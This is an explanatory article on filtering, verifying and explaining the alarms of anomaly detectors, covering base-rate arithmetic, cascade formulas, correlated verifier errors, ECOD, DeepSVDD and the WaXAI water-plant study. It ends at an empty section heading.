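# Multi-stage verification of AI anomaly detectors: filtering alarms, checking them and explaining them to human operators

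## What anomaly detectors do and why their alarms need checking

An anomaly detector is a program that scores how unusual incoming data are and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Engineers use these programs to monitor water plants, power stations, computer networks, hospital patients and other AI systems. Multi-stage verification adds further checks between the detector's flag and the human operator who must act on it. These checks are needed because real faults are rare, so a detector that appears accurate can still produce a hundred false alarms for every true one.

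Anomaly detection is attractive because nobody has to list in advance everything that can go wrong. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts it with signature detection, in which engineers write down the patterns of known attacks and a program looks for matches. A signature detector has no entry for an attack that nobody has yet described. An anomaly detector may pick up such an attack, or an employee abusing legitimate access, because either one departs from the usual pattern. But unusual events can also be harmless, such as a pump being switched off for repair or network traffic changing on a public holiday. The detector's score measures only the departure from the usual pattern, so somebody still has to find out the reason for it.

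### From data to a flag

The input is usually a stream that engineers cut into pieces, such as ten seconds of readings from every sensor in a plant, one network connection, or one line of a log. The detector trains on data from normal operation. In one common design, a model learns to predict the next readings, and the anomaly score is the gap between the prediction and the measurement. For example, if a tank's inlet valve is open and its outlet is shut, the level should rise, so a sensor reading that shows it falling produces a high score.

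A window that scores above the threshold becomes a candidate, which the detector has flagged but no later stage has yet confirmed or discarded. A candidate that reaches a human operator is an alarm, and it is a false alarm if nothing was wrong. A missed fault is a real fault or attack for which no alarm reaches the operator, either because the detector never flagged it or because a later stage discarded it.

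Normal and faulty data sometimes get the same scores, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Suppose that normal windows score between 0 and 3 and faulty ones between 2 and 8. With the threshold at 2, the detector catches every fault but also flags normal windows that score between 2 and 3. Raising the threshold to 3 removes those false alarms, but the detector then misses faults that score between 2 and 3. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the designer needs a score that separates the two groups better, or more evidence about the cases in the overlap.

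Hand-written rules involve the same trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the network-intrusion rules that security teams use, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increased analysts' workload, though practitioners believe such rules widen coverage.

### How to measure a detector

Recall is the share of real faults that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Engineers can estimate both by running the detector on data in which the faults are already known. The operator cares about precision, which is the share of alarms that are real. Precision depends on recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are real faults.

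It is easy to confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, and Axelsson's article uses "false-alarm rate" for both. Even if a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 99 percent of its alarms may well be false.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless here. If one window in 10,000 is abnormal, a program that never flags anything is right 99.99 percent of the time.

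A more practical measure is recall within the alarm budget, which is the number of false alarms operators have time to examine each day. It is the share of faults a detector catches once engineers have set its threshold high enough to stay within that budget. Suppose detector A catches 95 percent of faults at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent but only 40 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent, while detector B catches 85 and 70 percent at those rates. A looks better in a table of results at the 1 percent rate, but B is the better choice for a control room that can handle only the 0.1 percent rate.

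### The base-rate example

A detector might examine 10,000 time windows a day, one of which is abnormal. Its recall of 0.95 and false-alarm rate of 1 percent sound respectable.

Of the 9,999 normal windows, the detector flags 1 percent, or about 100. It flags the one abnormal window with probability 0.95. So on an average day there are 0.95 true alarms among roughly 101, and

precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094,

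or about 0.9 percent. An operator who picks up one of these alarms has less than one chance in a hundred of finding a fault behind it.

Better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that caught every fault, at the same false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 0.99 percent. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, as the next table shows. The table holds recall at 0.95 throughout, which is generous, since raising a threshold normally reduces recall somewhat.

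| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 49% |
| 0.001% | about 1 every ten days | 90% |

To make an alarm roughly as likely to be true as false, the designer has to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold.

The argument in this form comes from Axelsson, who brought it to intrusion detection from Bayesian statistics. Axelsson first illustrates it with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people so heavily outnumber the sick. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even with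 perfect recall, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm for every two true ones, a precision of 66 percent. With recall at 0.7, precision is 58 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to about 2 percent. Axelsson judges that at this level nobody would care any longer when the alarm went off.

Axelsson makes plain that the installation is invented and its numbers are assumptions. The result also depends on what is counted. A real fault often lasts for many windows, which gives the detector several chances to catch it, and false alarms also come in bunches, so 100 flagged windows may amount to ten disturbances. Axelsson concedes that the assumption of one event per attack is weaker for anomaly detectors than for signature detectors. Grouping windows into events improves the result, but precision would have to rise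 a great deal from 0.9 percent to be acceptable. Axelsson saw no reason to expect the problem to ease with time, since faster computers produce more records to examine while the number of intrusions is unlikely to grow as fast.

### What alarm load looks like in practice

Much of the evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. The figure people quote most readily, 99 percent, comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), but nobody measured it.

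Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centers, whom they reached through professional contacts. One of them, a lead analyst at a British company that monitors other firms' networks, said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. The 99 percent figure is based only on that remark. The researchers also surveyed 20 practitioners online. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Ten respondents gave some indication of how many alerts they processed and how many were legitimate. One put the real threats at 1 in 100, or 99 percent false, and another at 50 in 200, or 75 percent false.

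In the interviews, several analysts distinguished false alarms, where no security event had occurred, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the tool had correctly matched its rule but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the behaviour. For example, many companies knowingly run old, vulnerable versions of Java, so a rule that looks for those versions fires constantly and correctly. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99 percent consisted mostly of benign triggers and did not measure the technology's performance. Later papers have omitted this qualification. For example, *GARNET* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reducing alerts with language models, cites the study as reporting that approximately 99 percent of alerts are false positives.

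The distinction matters a lot to the designer but hardly affects the operator's workload, since a benign trigger still takes time to examine even though nothing is wrong. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unfamiliar network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool, which another team had installed without telling anyone. The traffic really was abnormal, so a better scoring method would have flagged it with more confidence. Only a later check with access to the right information, in this case a record of recent changes, could have cleared it.

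Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million alerts that a network monitoring tool produced at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The tool produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, an average of at least one every 3.6 seconds, for a security team of nine. From 2020, an automatic router handled some of them without human involvement. Yang and colleagues could link only 0.01 percent of the alerts to successful attacks. They classed 49 percent as benign triggers and at least 27 percent as failed attack attempts that did no damage.

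Even the 0.01 percent can make the tool look more effective than it was, because it corresponds to more than 11,000 alerts, while the centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in those years. One compromised database server accounted for about 1,100 alerts in November 2021, nearly all from its attempts to break into other machines. Despite their volume, the network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 attacks. Yang and colleagues warn that their data come from a single research facility with an unusually open network, so the percentages should not be applied to a bank or a factory.

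Industrial plants have dealt with the problem for longer and have rules of thumb for it. The two main documents are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), the standard that engineers know as ISA-18.2, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported a fourth edition of EEMUA 191 in December 2024. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guidance note from Britain's chemical engineers, tabulates the targets from both documents. In steady operation, an operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes; about two is sub-optimal and more than two is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess a situation, correct it and watch the reading return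 to normal before handling the next alarm. These targets are based more on experience than on experiments; the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* attributes them largely to the practice of the companies on the committees.

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The 100 false alarms from the detector in the worked example would use up more than two thirds of that allowance, before counting the plant's ordinary alarms.

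Plants often exceed the target even without a learned detector. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. In normal operation, about a third met the target, roughly another quarter received between one and two alarms per ten minutes, and the remaining four in ten or so received more. The survey is old and may not describe today's control rooms. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. The control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, only two to three every ten minutes, and operators routinely ignored them. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, asks in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm be relevant to the operator and have a defined response. An anomaly score alone cannot meet that requirement.

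### A common test plant, and the order of the stages

Many experiments in this field use Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. Its best-known dataset covers eleven days of readings from 51 sensors and actuators (the valves and pumps that carry out commands). The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and researchers staged 36 attacks over the last four.

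A candidate from such a plant can pass through six stages: detect, filter, verify, explain, decide and act. Suppose that an attacker makes a tank's level sensor report a false reading. The anomaly detector scores the window of readings and flags it. A filter then discards the candidate if, for instance, the deviation lasts only a second. This stage takes little compute and uses a fixed rule, a statistical test or a trained classifier. A verifier re-examines the remaining candidates with more evidence or a stronger model, and might compare the reported level with the flow through the inlet pipe. The explanation stage tells the operator which readings drove the score, ideally with the level sensor ranked first. The operator decides whether the tank or the sensor is at fault. Somebody then acts on that decision, perhaps by switching the inlet valve to manual control.

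Engineers call the automatic part of this chain a cascade because each stage receives only what the previous stage passed on. A later check can therefore remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a fault that an earlier stage discarded. Some designs change the order and send a candidate alarm to the operator only if its explanation passes a test.

Human operators can also fail to act on a real alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that when attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed detection tool raised an alarm about the malware. Target's security team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

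## How adding a check changes false alarms and missed faults

A designer can add a second check to an anomaly detector in series or in parallel. In series, as in a cascade, a candidate becomes an alarm only if it passes both stages, which removes false alarms but loses some real faults. In parallel, both stages examine every window and either one can raise an alarm, which catches more faults but produces more false alarms.

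### The formulas for series and parallel

Call the detector's recall r₁ and its false-alarm rate f₁. Of the candidates that reach the verifier, let r₂ be the share of real faults that it passes on, and f₂ the share of false candidates that it passes on. A fault has to get through both stages to become an alarm, so in series

recall = r₁ × r₂

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

A third stage adds a third factor to each line. Since no factor can exceed 1, the recall of a cascade cannot exceed that of its first stage. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured recall on two practice websites with known security holes. A scanner found 70 of 87 real vulnerabilities. A language model re-examined only the scanner's findings, so it could not recover the 17 vulnerabilities the scanner had missed. It kept 54 of the 70, which made the cascade's recall 0.805 ×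 0.771 = 0.621.

In parallel, the system misses a fault only if both detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, then

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Here r₂ and f₂ are rates over all windows, because the second detector examines all of them.

The next table uses the earlier example of a day with 10,000 windows, one of them abnormal. Every detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the detectors' errors are independent. The last row shows a vote in which at least two of three detectors must flag a window.

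| Arrangement | Recall | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.95 | about 100 | 0.9% |
| Two in series | 0.90 | about 1 | 47% |
| Two in parallel | 0.998 | about 199 | 0.5% |
| Two out of three | 0.993 | about 3 | 25% |

The vote beats the single detector on every measure, but all three detectors have to examine every window, and the figures assume that the detectors err independently, which is unlikely if they read the same sensors. The series arrangement needs much less computation. Its second stage examines only the 101 or so candidates that the first one flags, so it can use a hundred times as much computation per window as the first and still only double the total. The verifier can therefore be a large model, or a program that consults several other sources of data.

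### Adding verifiers to the worked example

A verifier is usually a different program from the detector and has different error rates. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the real faults that reach it and 10 percent of the false candidates. Recall drops from 0.95 to 0.855, false alarms drop from about 100 a day to about 10, and precision rises to nearly 8 percent. A second verifier with the same pass rates lowers recall to 0.77, cuts false alarms to about one a day, and raises precision to 43 percent.

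The detector's candidates contain one real fault for every 105 false ones. Each verifier keeps nine times as large a share of the real faults as of the false candidates, so it multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by nine. After the first verifier, there is one real fault for every 12 or so false alarms, and after the second, one for about every 1.3.

A verifier that kept 99 percent of real faults and 11 percent of false candidates would also multiply the odds that an alarm is real by nine. Precision would be the same, but this verifier would lose only a tenth as many faults. A report that gives only the gain in precision therefore omits the share of real faults that the verifier rejects.

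### When the check is worth the faults it loses

Adding the first verifier avoids about 90 false alarms a day and loses 0.095 faults a day, or roughly one fault every ten or eleven days. It pays only if

cost of a missed fault ÷ cost of a false alarm < false alarms avoided ÷ faults lost

In this case the right-hand side is 89.99 / 0.095, or about 947. If one missed fault does more harm than 947 false alarms, the operators are better off without the verifier.

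The same calculation gets less favourable with every stage, because fewer false candidates remain to remove.

| Stages | Recall | False alarms a day | Precision | The latest stage pays if a missed fault costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% | |
| One verifier | 0.855 | 10 | 7.9% | 947 false alarms |
| Two verifiers | 0.77 | 1 | 43% | 105 false alarms |
| Three verifiers | 0.69 | 0.1 | 87% | 12 false alarms |

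At ten minutes each, 947 false alarms take about 158 hours of an operator's time, or roughly four working weeks. Many industrial faults cost more than an operator's wages for that time, so by this estimate many plants would be better off without the verifier.

However, this calculation assumes that operators examine every alarm, and with 100 false alarms a day they probably won't. Suppose they have time for ten alarms a day and pick them at random. Without a verifier, they examine about a tenth of the alarms and find 0.09 faults a day. With one verifier, they can examine nearly all the alarms and find 0.79. With two, they can examine every alarm but find slightly fewer faults, 0.77, because the second verifier discards some real ones. So when there are more alarms than operators can examine, a check that loses some faults can still increase the number they find. Once operators have time for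 all the alarms, further checks mostly lose faults.

The break-even point also depends on the base rate. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the language model removed 10 false findings and 16 real ones, so using it would be worthwhile only if a missed vulnerability did less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is a very poor trade-off, but 87 of the 200 test cases were real vulnerabilities. If the pass rates stayed the same but only one window in 10,000 were abnormal, the model would remove about 48 false alarms for every 0.22 faults lost, and the break-even point would be near 219. The pass rates are rough because the experiment included only 21 false findings.

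### When the stages make the same mistakes

The series formula is exact as long as f₂ is the share of the detector's false candidates that the verifier passes. Designers make a mistake when they instead use the verifier's pass rate on ordinary normal data. The detector's false candidates are the normal windows that look most like faults, so they may well mislead the verifier too.

A second model that scores the same readings will probably also flag a pump that is off for repair. A much simpler program that could read the maintenance log would dismiss that alarm. If the verifier passes half of the false candidates rather than a tenth, 50 false alarms a day remain instead of 10, and precision is 1.7 percent instead of 8.

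Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when designers chain several checks that share weaknesses. Han's subject is language models that check answers, but the mathematics carries over to false candidates. Each false candidate has its own probability of passing a check, and the average of these probabilities is a. If the probabilities differ, the candidates that survive the first check are mostly the ones with high probabilities, so the next check removes a smaller share of them. The share that passes two checks is

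a² + ρa(1 − a)

where ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts on the same false candidate. With a = 0.1 and independent checks, 1 percent of false candidates survive both. With ρ = 0.3, 3.7 percent survive. In the worked example, that means nearly four false alarms a day after two verifiers instead of one. If the verdicts on real faults are equally correlated, recall is slightly better than the independent figure, 0.80 instead of 0.77, because the second verifier tends to reject faults that the first has already discarded. Precision still drops from 43 percent to about 18.

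The gap grows with the number of checks. In Han's main example, half of the answers are correct at the start, each check passes every correct answer and 30 percent of the wrong ones, and the correlation is 0.3. After five checks, a designer who assumed independence would expect 99.8 percent of the surviving answers to be correct, but the true figure is 95.3 percent. If some errors always get past this kind of verifier, more of the same checks will not remove them. In the worked example, five such windows a day would mean at least five false alarms a day, however many copies of the verifier the designer added.

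Adding more checks can reduce precision. Han gives an example in which each check passes 67 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Among answers that pass every check, the share that are correct peaks at 79 percent after five checks and falls to 62 percent after twenty. This happens because some wrong answers almost always pass, but few correct ones do, so a long chain eventually removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. The theory assumes all the checks have the same weaknesses, and Han tested it only on simulated data.

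The correlation is easy to estimate. An engineer can collect 1,000 of the detector's known false candidates and run the verifier twice on each. If the verifier passes 100 on each run, about 10 would be expected to pass both times if the runs were independent. If 37 do, the correlation is 0.3. This works for a verifier whose output varies from run to run. With two different verifiers, the engineer can count the false candidates that pass both.

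### Evidence that independent work produces shared errors

The best-known experiment on shared errors, reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether ordinary programs fail on different inputs when they are written separately. Engineers had assumed this when they proposed commissioning several programs from the same specification and letting the majority decide. Twenty-seven students at two universities separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran every program on a million random inputs. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs, given how often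 each program failed.

Programs from different universities failed together too. Some shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out one of these cases. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application and say it does not show that the technique fails. Some of the technique's proponents criticised the experiment anyway, as Knight and Leveson recount in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

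In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages, and tested them on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Voting still helped a lot, as a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Shared errors are a reason to expect an extra check to help less than the formula predicts, and how much less has to be measured.

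A designer can now get a dozen verifiers by calling a dozen language models, but the models' errors tend to be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

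Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar result using a measure of agreement between two models that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given each model's accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A stronger verifier should therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them may coincide with the mistakes of the model it checks.

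Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items for which the majority of 100 human annotators supplied the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k models into a number of effective votes,

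effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and an error correlation of φ = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and its best single member was right on 71.8 percent. Nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

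Switching to another company's model helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a verifier from another family was often more useful than one from the same family, and that the advantage was larger over a model checking its own work. But a correlation of 0.34 is still high. *SynthAVE*'s 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5.

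These studies used exam questions, sentence pairs and shop listings, so their correlations should not be applied directly to pumps or network traffic. But they do make independence a poor default assumption. New evidence probably helps more than another opinion on the same evidence. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that look for fabricated citations, two models missed the same 30 fabricated entries. The paper suggests checking such entries against outside records, which is how the maintenance log is used in the pump example.

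### Checking only the uncertain candidates

A two-threshold design sends the verifier only the doubtful candidates, whereas the designs discussed so far send it every candidate. The system immediately raises an alarm for candidates that score above the upper threshold, discards those below the lower threshold, and sends the rest to the verifier.

*O-VAD* (Yuan, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to look for faults in industrial videos. A model that interprets images and text gives each candidate fault a confidence between 0 and 1. Candidates above 0.8 skip the check, and the system discards those below 0.2. For the rest, the model examines the relevant frames again and gives a second verdict with its own confidence. If the second verdict confirms the fault, the system multiplies the original confidence by the new one. If not, it multiplies the original by one minus the new one. The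 system keeps the candidate if the result is at least 0.3. For example, a candidate that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.54 after a confirmation with confidence 0.9, and at 0.06 after a rejection with the same confidence.

When Yuan and colleagues removed the check, the system became worse at ranking abnormal videos above normal ones in all four groups they tested. The probability of ranking such a pair correctly fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for sticky rollers, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 for rubber bands. The effect on final decisions was less clear. Precision and recall did not change for liquids, and for screws both were slightly better without the check.

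The work the design saves depends on how many candidates fall in the middle band. The next table divides the worked example's 100 false candidates and 0.95 real faults among the bands. The division is invented, and the verifier is assumed to keep 90 percent of real faults and 10 percent of false candidates, whatever their score.

| Score | False candidates | Real faults | What happens | False alarms | Faults reaching the operator |
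|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 0.50 | Immediate alarm | 5 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 55 | 0.43 | Verifier | 5.5 | 0.39 |
| Low | 40 | 0.02 | Discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 0.95 | | 10.5 | 0.89 |

The verifier now examines about 55 candidates a day instead of 101, or 45 percent fewer. The operator's false alarms rise only slightly, from 10 to 10.5 a day, and recall rises from 0.855 to 0.89. Nearly all of the reduction in the verifier's work comes from the lower threshold, because most candidates are false and few score high. The upper threshold mainly raises recall, because the verifier can no longer discard the most obvious faults.

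The break-even condition helps set the upper threshold. Checking the high-scoring candidates as well would avoid 4.5 false alarms but miss 0.05 more faults, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed fault were less than 90 times as bad as a false alarm. For the middle band, the limit is about 1,150 times. A plant that considers a missed fault 500 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore check the middle band and raise alarms for high-scoring candidates without checking them.

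That advice works only if high scores are good evidence of a fault. Where most false alarms come from unusual but legitimate events, such as the pump under repair, harmless candidates can score as high as real faults. An upper threshold would then send these harmless candidates to the operator without the check that could have cleared them.

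## The first stage: detectors and thresholds

A cascade cannot recover a fault that its first detector misses, so designers set the first threshold low and accept many false candidates. The number of candidates the next stage can examine limits how low the threshold can be, but that stage can usually examine far more than an operator could.

Suppose that lowering the detector's threshold in the worked example raises its recall from 0.95 to 0.99 and its false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent. The verifier then receives about 500 false candidates a day instead of 100. If it still keeps 90 percent of real faults and 10 percent of false candidates, final recall rises from 0.855 to 0.891 and false alarms rise from 10 a day to 50. The lower threshold therefore finds 0.036 more faults a day but produces 40 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than about 1,100 false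 alarms. The verifier's pass rates would probably change too, because the extra candidates have lower scores, which should make both false candidates and faint real faults easier to dismiss.

Another way to raise recall is to run two different detectors in parallel. A study on the SWaT water plant did this with ECOD and DeepSVDD, which measure abnormality in very different ways.

### ECOD: adding up tail probabilities

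ECOD (empirical-cumulative-distribution-based outlier detection) gives a reading a high score if its values are unusually high or low for their sensors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*ECOD*, 2022) designed it to have no settings to tune except the threshold the user applies to the score.

For each variable j, the program computes two shares from the n readings in the data:

Lⱼ(z) = share of readings at or below z

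Rⱼ(z) = share of readings at or above z

A very low value has a small L and a very high value has a small R. The program also computes each variable's skewness, which is negative if the longer tail is on the low side and positive if it is on the high side. It then scores a reading x in three ways, using natural logarithms:

left score = −Σ ln Lⱼ(xⱼ)

right score = −Σ ln Rⱼ(xⱼ)

automatic score = −Σ ln Tⱼ(xⱼ)

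where T is L for variables with negative skewness and R for the others. The final score is the largest of the three.

A made-up example has 1,000 readings from three sensors, including one reading with a high tank level, a low inlet flow and an ordinary pressure.

| Sensor | Readings at or below | Readings at or above | Longer tail | −ln L | −ln R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 996 | 5 | High | 0.00 | 5.30 |
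| Inlet flow | 20 | 981 | Low | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Pressure | 500 | 501 | High | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The left score is 4.61 and the right score is 6.01. The automatic score uses the right tail for level and pressure and the left tail for flow, which gives 5.30 + 3.91 + 0.69 = 9.90, so the final score is 9.90. A reading in the middle of all three ranges would score about 2.1.

The table also shows that the level contributed 5.30 to the score and the flow 3.91. Li and colleagues suggest comparing each contribution with a fixed limit such as −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which only the level exceeds here. ECOD can therefore rank the sensors without a separate explanation program.

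The skewness rule is a shortcut, used because trying every combination of high and low tails would take too long with many variables. It can choose the wrong tail. If the flow's longer tail were on the high side, the automatic score would be only 6.01, and the low flow would hardly add to it.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if the variables are independent, and in a water plant they are not. If a tank's level falls while its inlet is open and its outlet is shut, each value is ordinary on its own, so ECOD gives the combination a low score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption, and they found that ECOD did worse on datasets where the abnormal cases were not in the tail of any single variable.

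Summing over many sensors can also hide a fault in one of them. If 51 sensors were independent, normal readings would have a left or right score of about 51, with a standard deviation of about 7. A sensor value that only one reading in 1,000 reaches contributes 6.9 instead of the average 1, which raises the total by less than one standard deviation. Scoring each part of the plant separately reduces this problem.

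In tests on 30 public datasets, ECOD had the highest average score of 12 methods. It ranked an abnormal case above a normal one about 82 percent of the time. But more than 1 percent of the cases were abnormal in 29 of the datasets, and more than a third were in several, so the results give little idea of how precise its alarms would be in a plant where one window in 10,000 is abnormal. ECOD's speed is a clearer advantage for a first stage. Li and colleagues report that ECOD can process a million readings of 10,000 variables in two hours on a standard laptop.

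### DeepSVDD: distance from a learned centre

*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep Support Vector Data Description, or DeepSVDD. It trains a neural network to turn each normal reading into a short list of numbers, treated as a point in space, so that all these points are close to a fixed centre. A reading whose point is far from the centre is probably abnormal.

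Write φ(x; W) for the point that a network with weights W produces from reading x, and c for the centre. In the simpler version of the method, training looks for the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance of the training readings from the centre. The second penalises large weights in each layer l, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the anomaly score of a new reading is

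s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖²

If the centre is (1, 2), a reading that the network places at (1.3, 2.4) scores 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, while one placed at (3, 2) scores 4.

The network combines all the sensor readings before it measures the distance, so it can learn that an open inlet valve normally goes with a rising level. But the distance does not divide into one part per sensor, so the operator needs a separate program to find which readings caused a high score.

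Training can also fail if the network maps every input to the centre. The average distance is then zero, but faults get the same score as normal readings. The original method avoids this collapse by restricting the network's design, for example by leaving out the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) developed another remedy in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*.

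### WaXAI: both detectors on a water plant

*WaXAI* (Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu, 2024) ran both detectors on the SWaT data and added programs to explain their output. The paper came from Mathuros's master's thesis at the University of Bristol and won the best paper award at a workshop on industrial systems security. The team chose the two detectors because they were quick to train and run. *GiBy* (Venugopalan and Adepu, 2025), a later paper on another detector, reports that they were trained on about 24 minutes of data, or 1,440 records, for each of the plant's six process stages, although SWaT has seven days of normal operation. Detection took between 0.7 and 4.6 seconds with ECOD and about 16 seconds with DeepSVDD.

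*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that ECOD detected more attacks than DeepSVDD but also raised more false alarms. DeepSVDD caught some attacks that ECOD missed, and together they flagged 40 of the 41 attacks. The paper therefore recommends using both, which means the operator also receives the false alarms from both.

Neither the paper's abstract nor the press coverage gives a precision or a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to say how many false alarms the detectors would raise in a control room. Live Science's *AI 'hallucinations' can lead to catastrophic mistakes* quotes Rajvardhan Oak, a Microsoft scientist, as saying that ECOD had slightly higher recall and a slightly higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but gives no figures for either. Detecting 40 of 41 attacks is impressive only if the detectors raised few false alarms,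 since a detector that flags often enough will catch a long attack by chance.

Communications of the ACM also wrongly equates the 41 attacks with 5.77 percent of the 946,722 records, which is about 54,600 records. SWaT has one record per second, so the percentage must count every second of every attack, an average of about 22 minutes per attack. The 41 attacks include five that had no physical effect on the plant, which the earlier count of 36 excludes.

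When either detector flagged a reading, an explanation program ranked the sensors and actuators by how much they had contributed. The team tried SHAP, LIME, ALE and integrated gradients. SHAP divides the score among the inputs. Integrated gradients works only with DeepSVDD, because it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, and it was the fastest explainer used with that detector, at 5.3 seconds. Mathuros and colleagues compared how well the four programs worked. A ranking can still be wrong, and Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) considered it unclear how well such methods work in practice on industrial attacks.

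The operator then decides what to do, using the explanation, the plant's rules and other information. The University of Bristol said the team was also developing a score for the perceived correctness and confidence of each explanation, to help operators judge how much to rely on it. Live Science also described the score as still in development.

None of the automatic stages that Live Science describes discards a false candidate. The second detector adds candidates and the explanation programs describe them, which leaves the operator to reject the false ones. Live Science says this multi-stage method makes AI systems commit fewer mistakes, but that depends on whether the explanations help operators reject the right alarms, and the press accounts report no test of this with operators.

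The university and Live Science also presented the work as a way to tackle AI "hallucinations", a term that usually refers to false statements from language models. Eerke Boiten, a cybersecurity professor at De Montfort University, disagreed, telling Live Science that the research "is not about reducing hallucinations" but about responsible use of other AI methods that do not cause them. He is right about the detectors, because ECOD and DeepSVDD produce scores, and their typical errors are false alarms and missed faults.

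### GiBy: separate limits for each sensor

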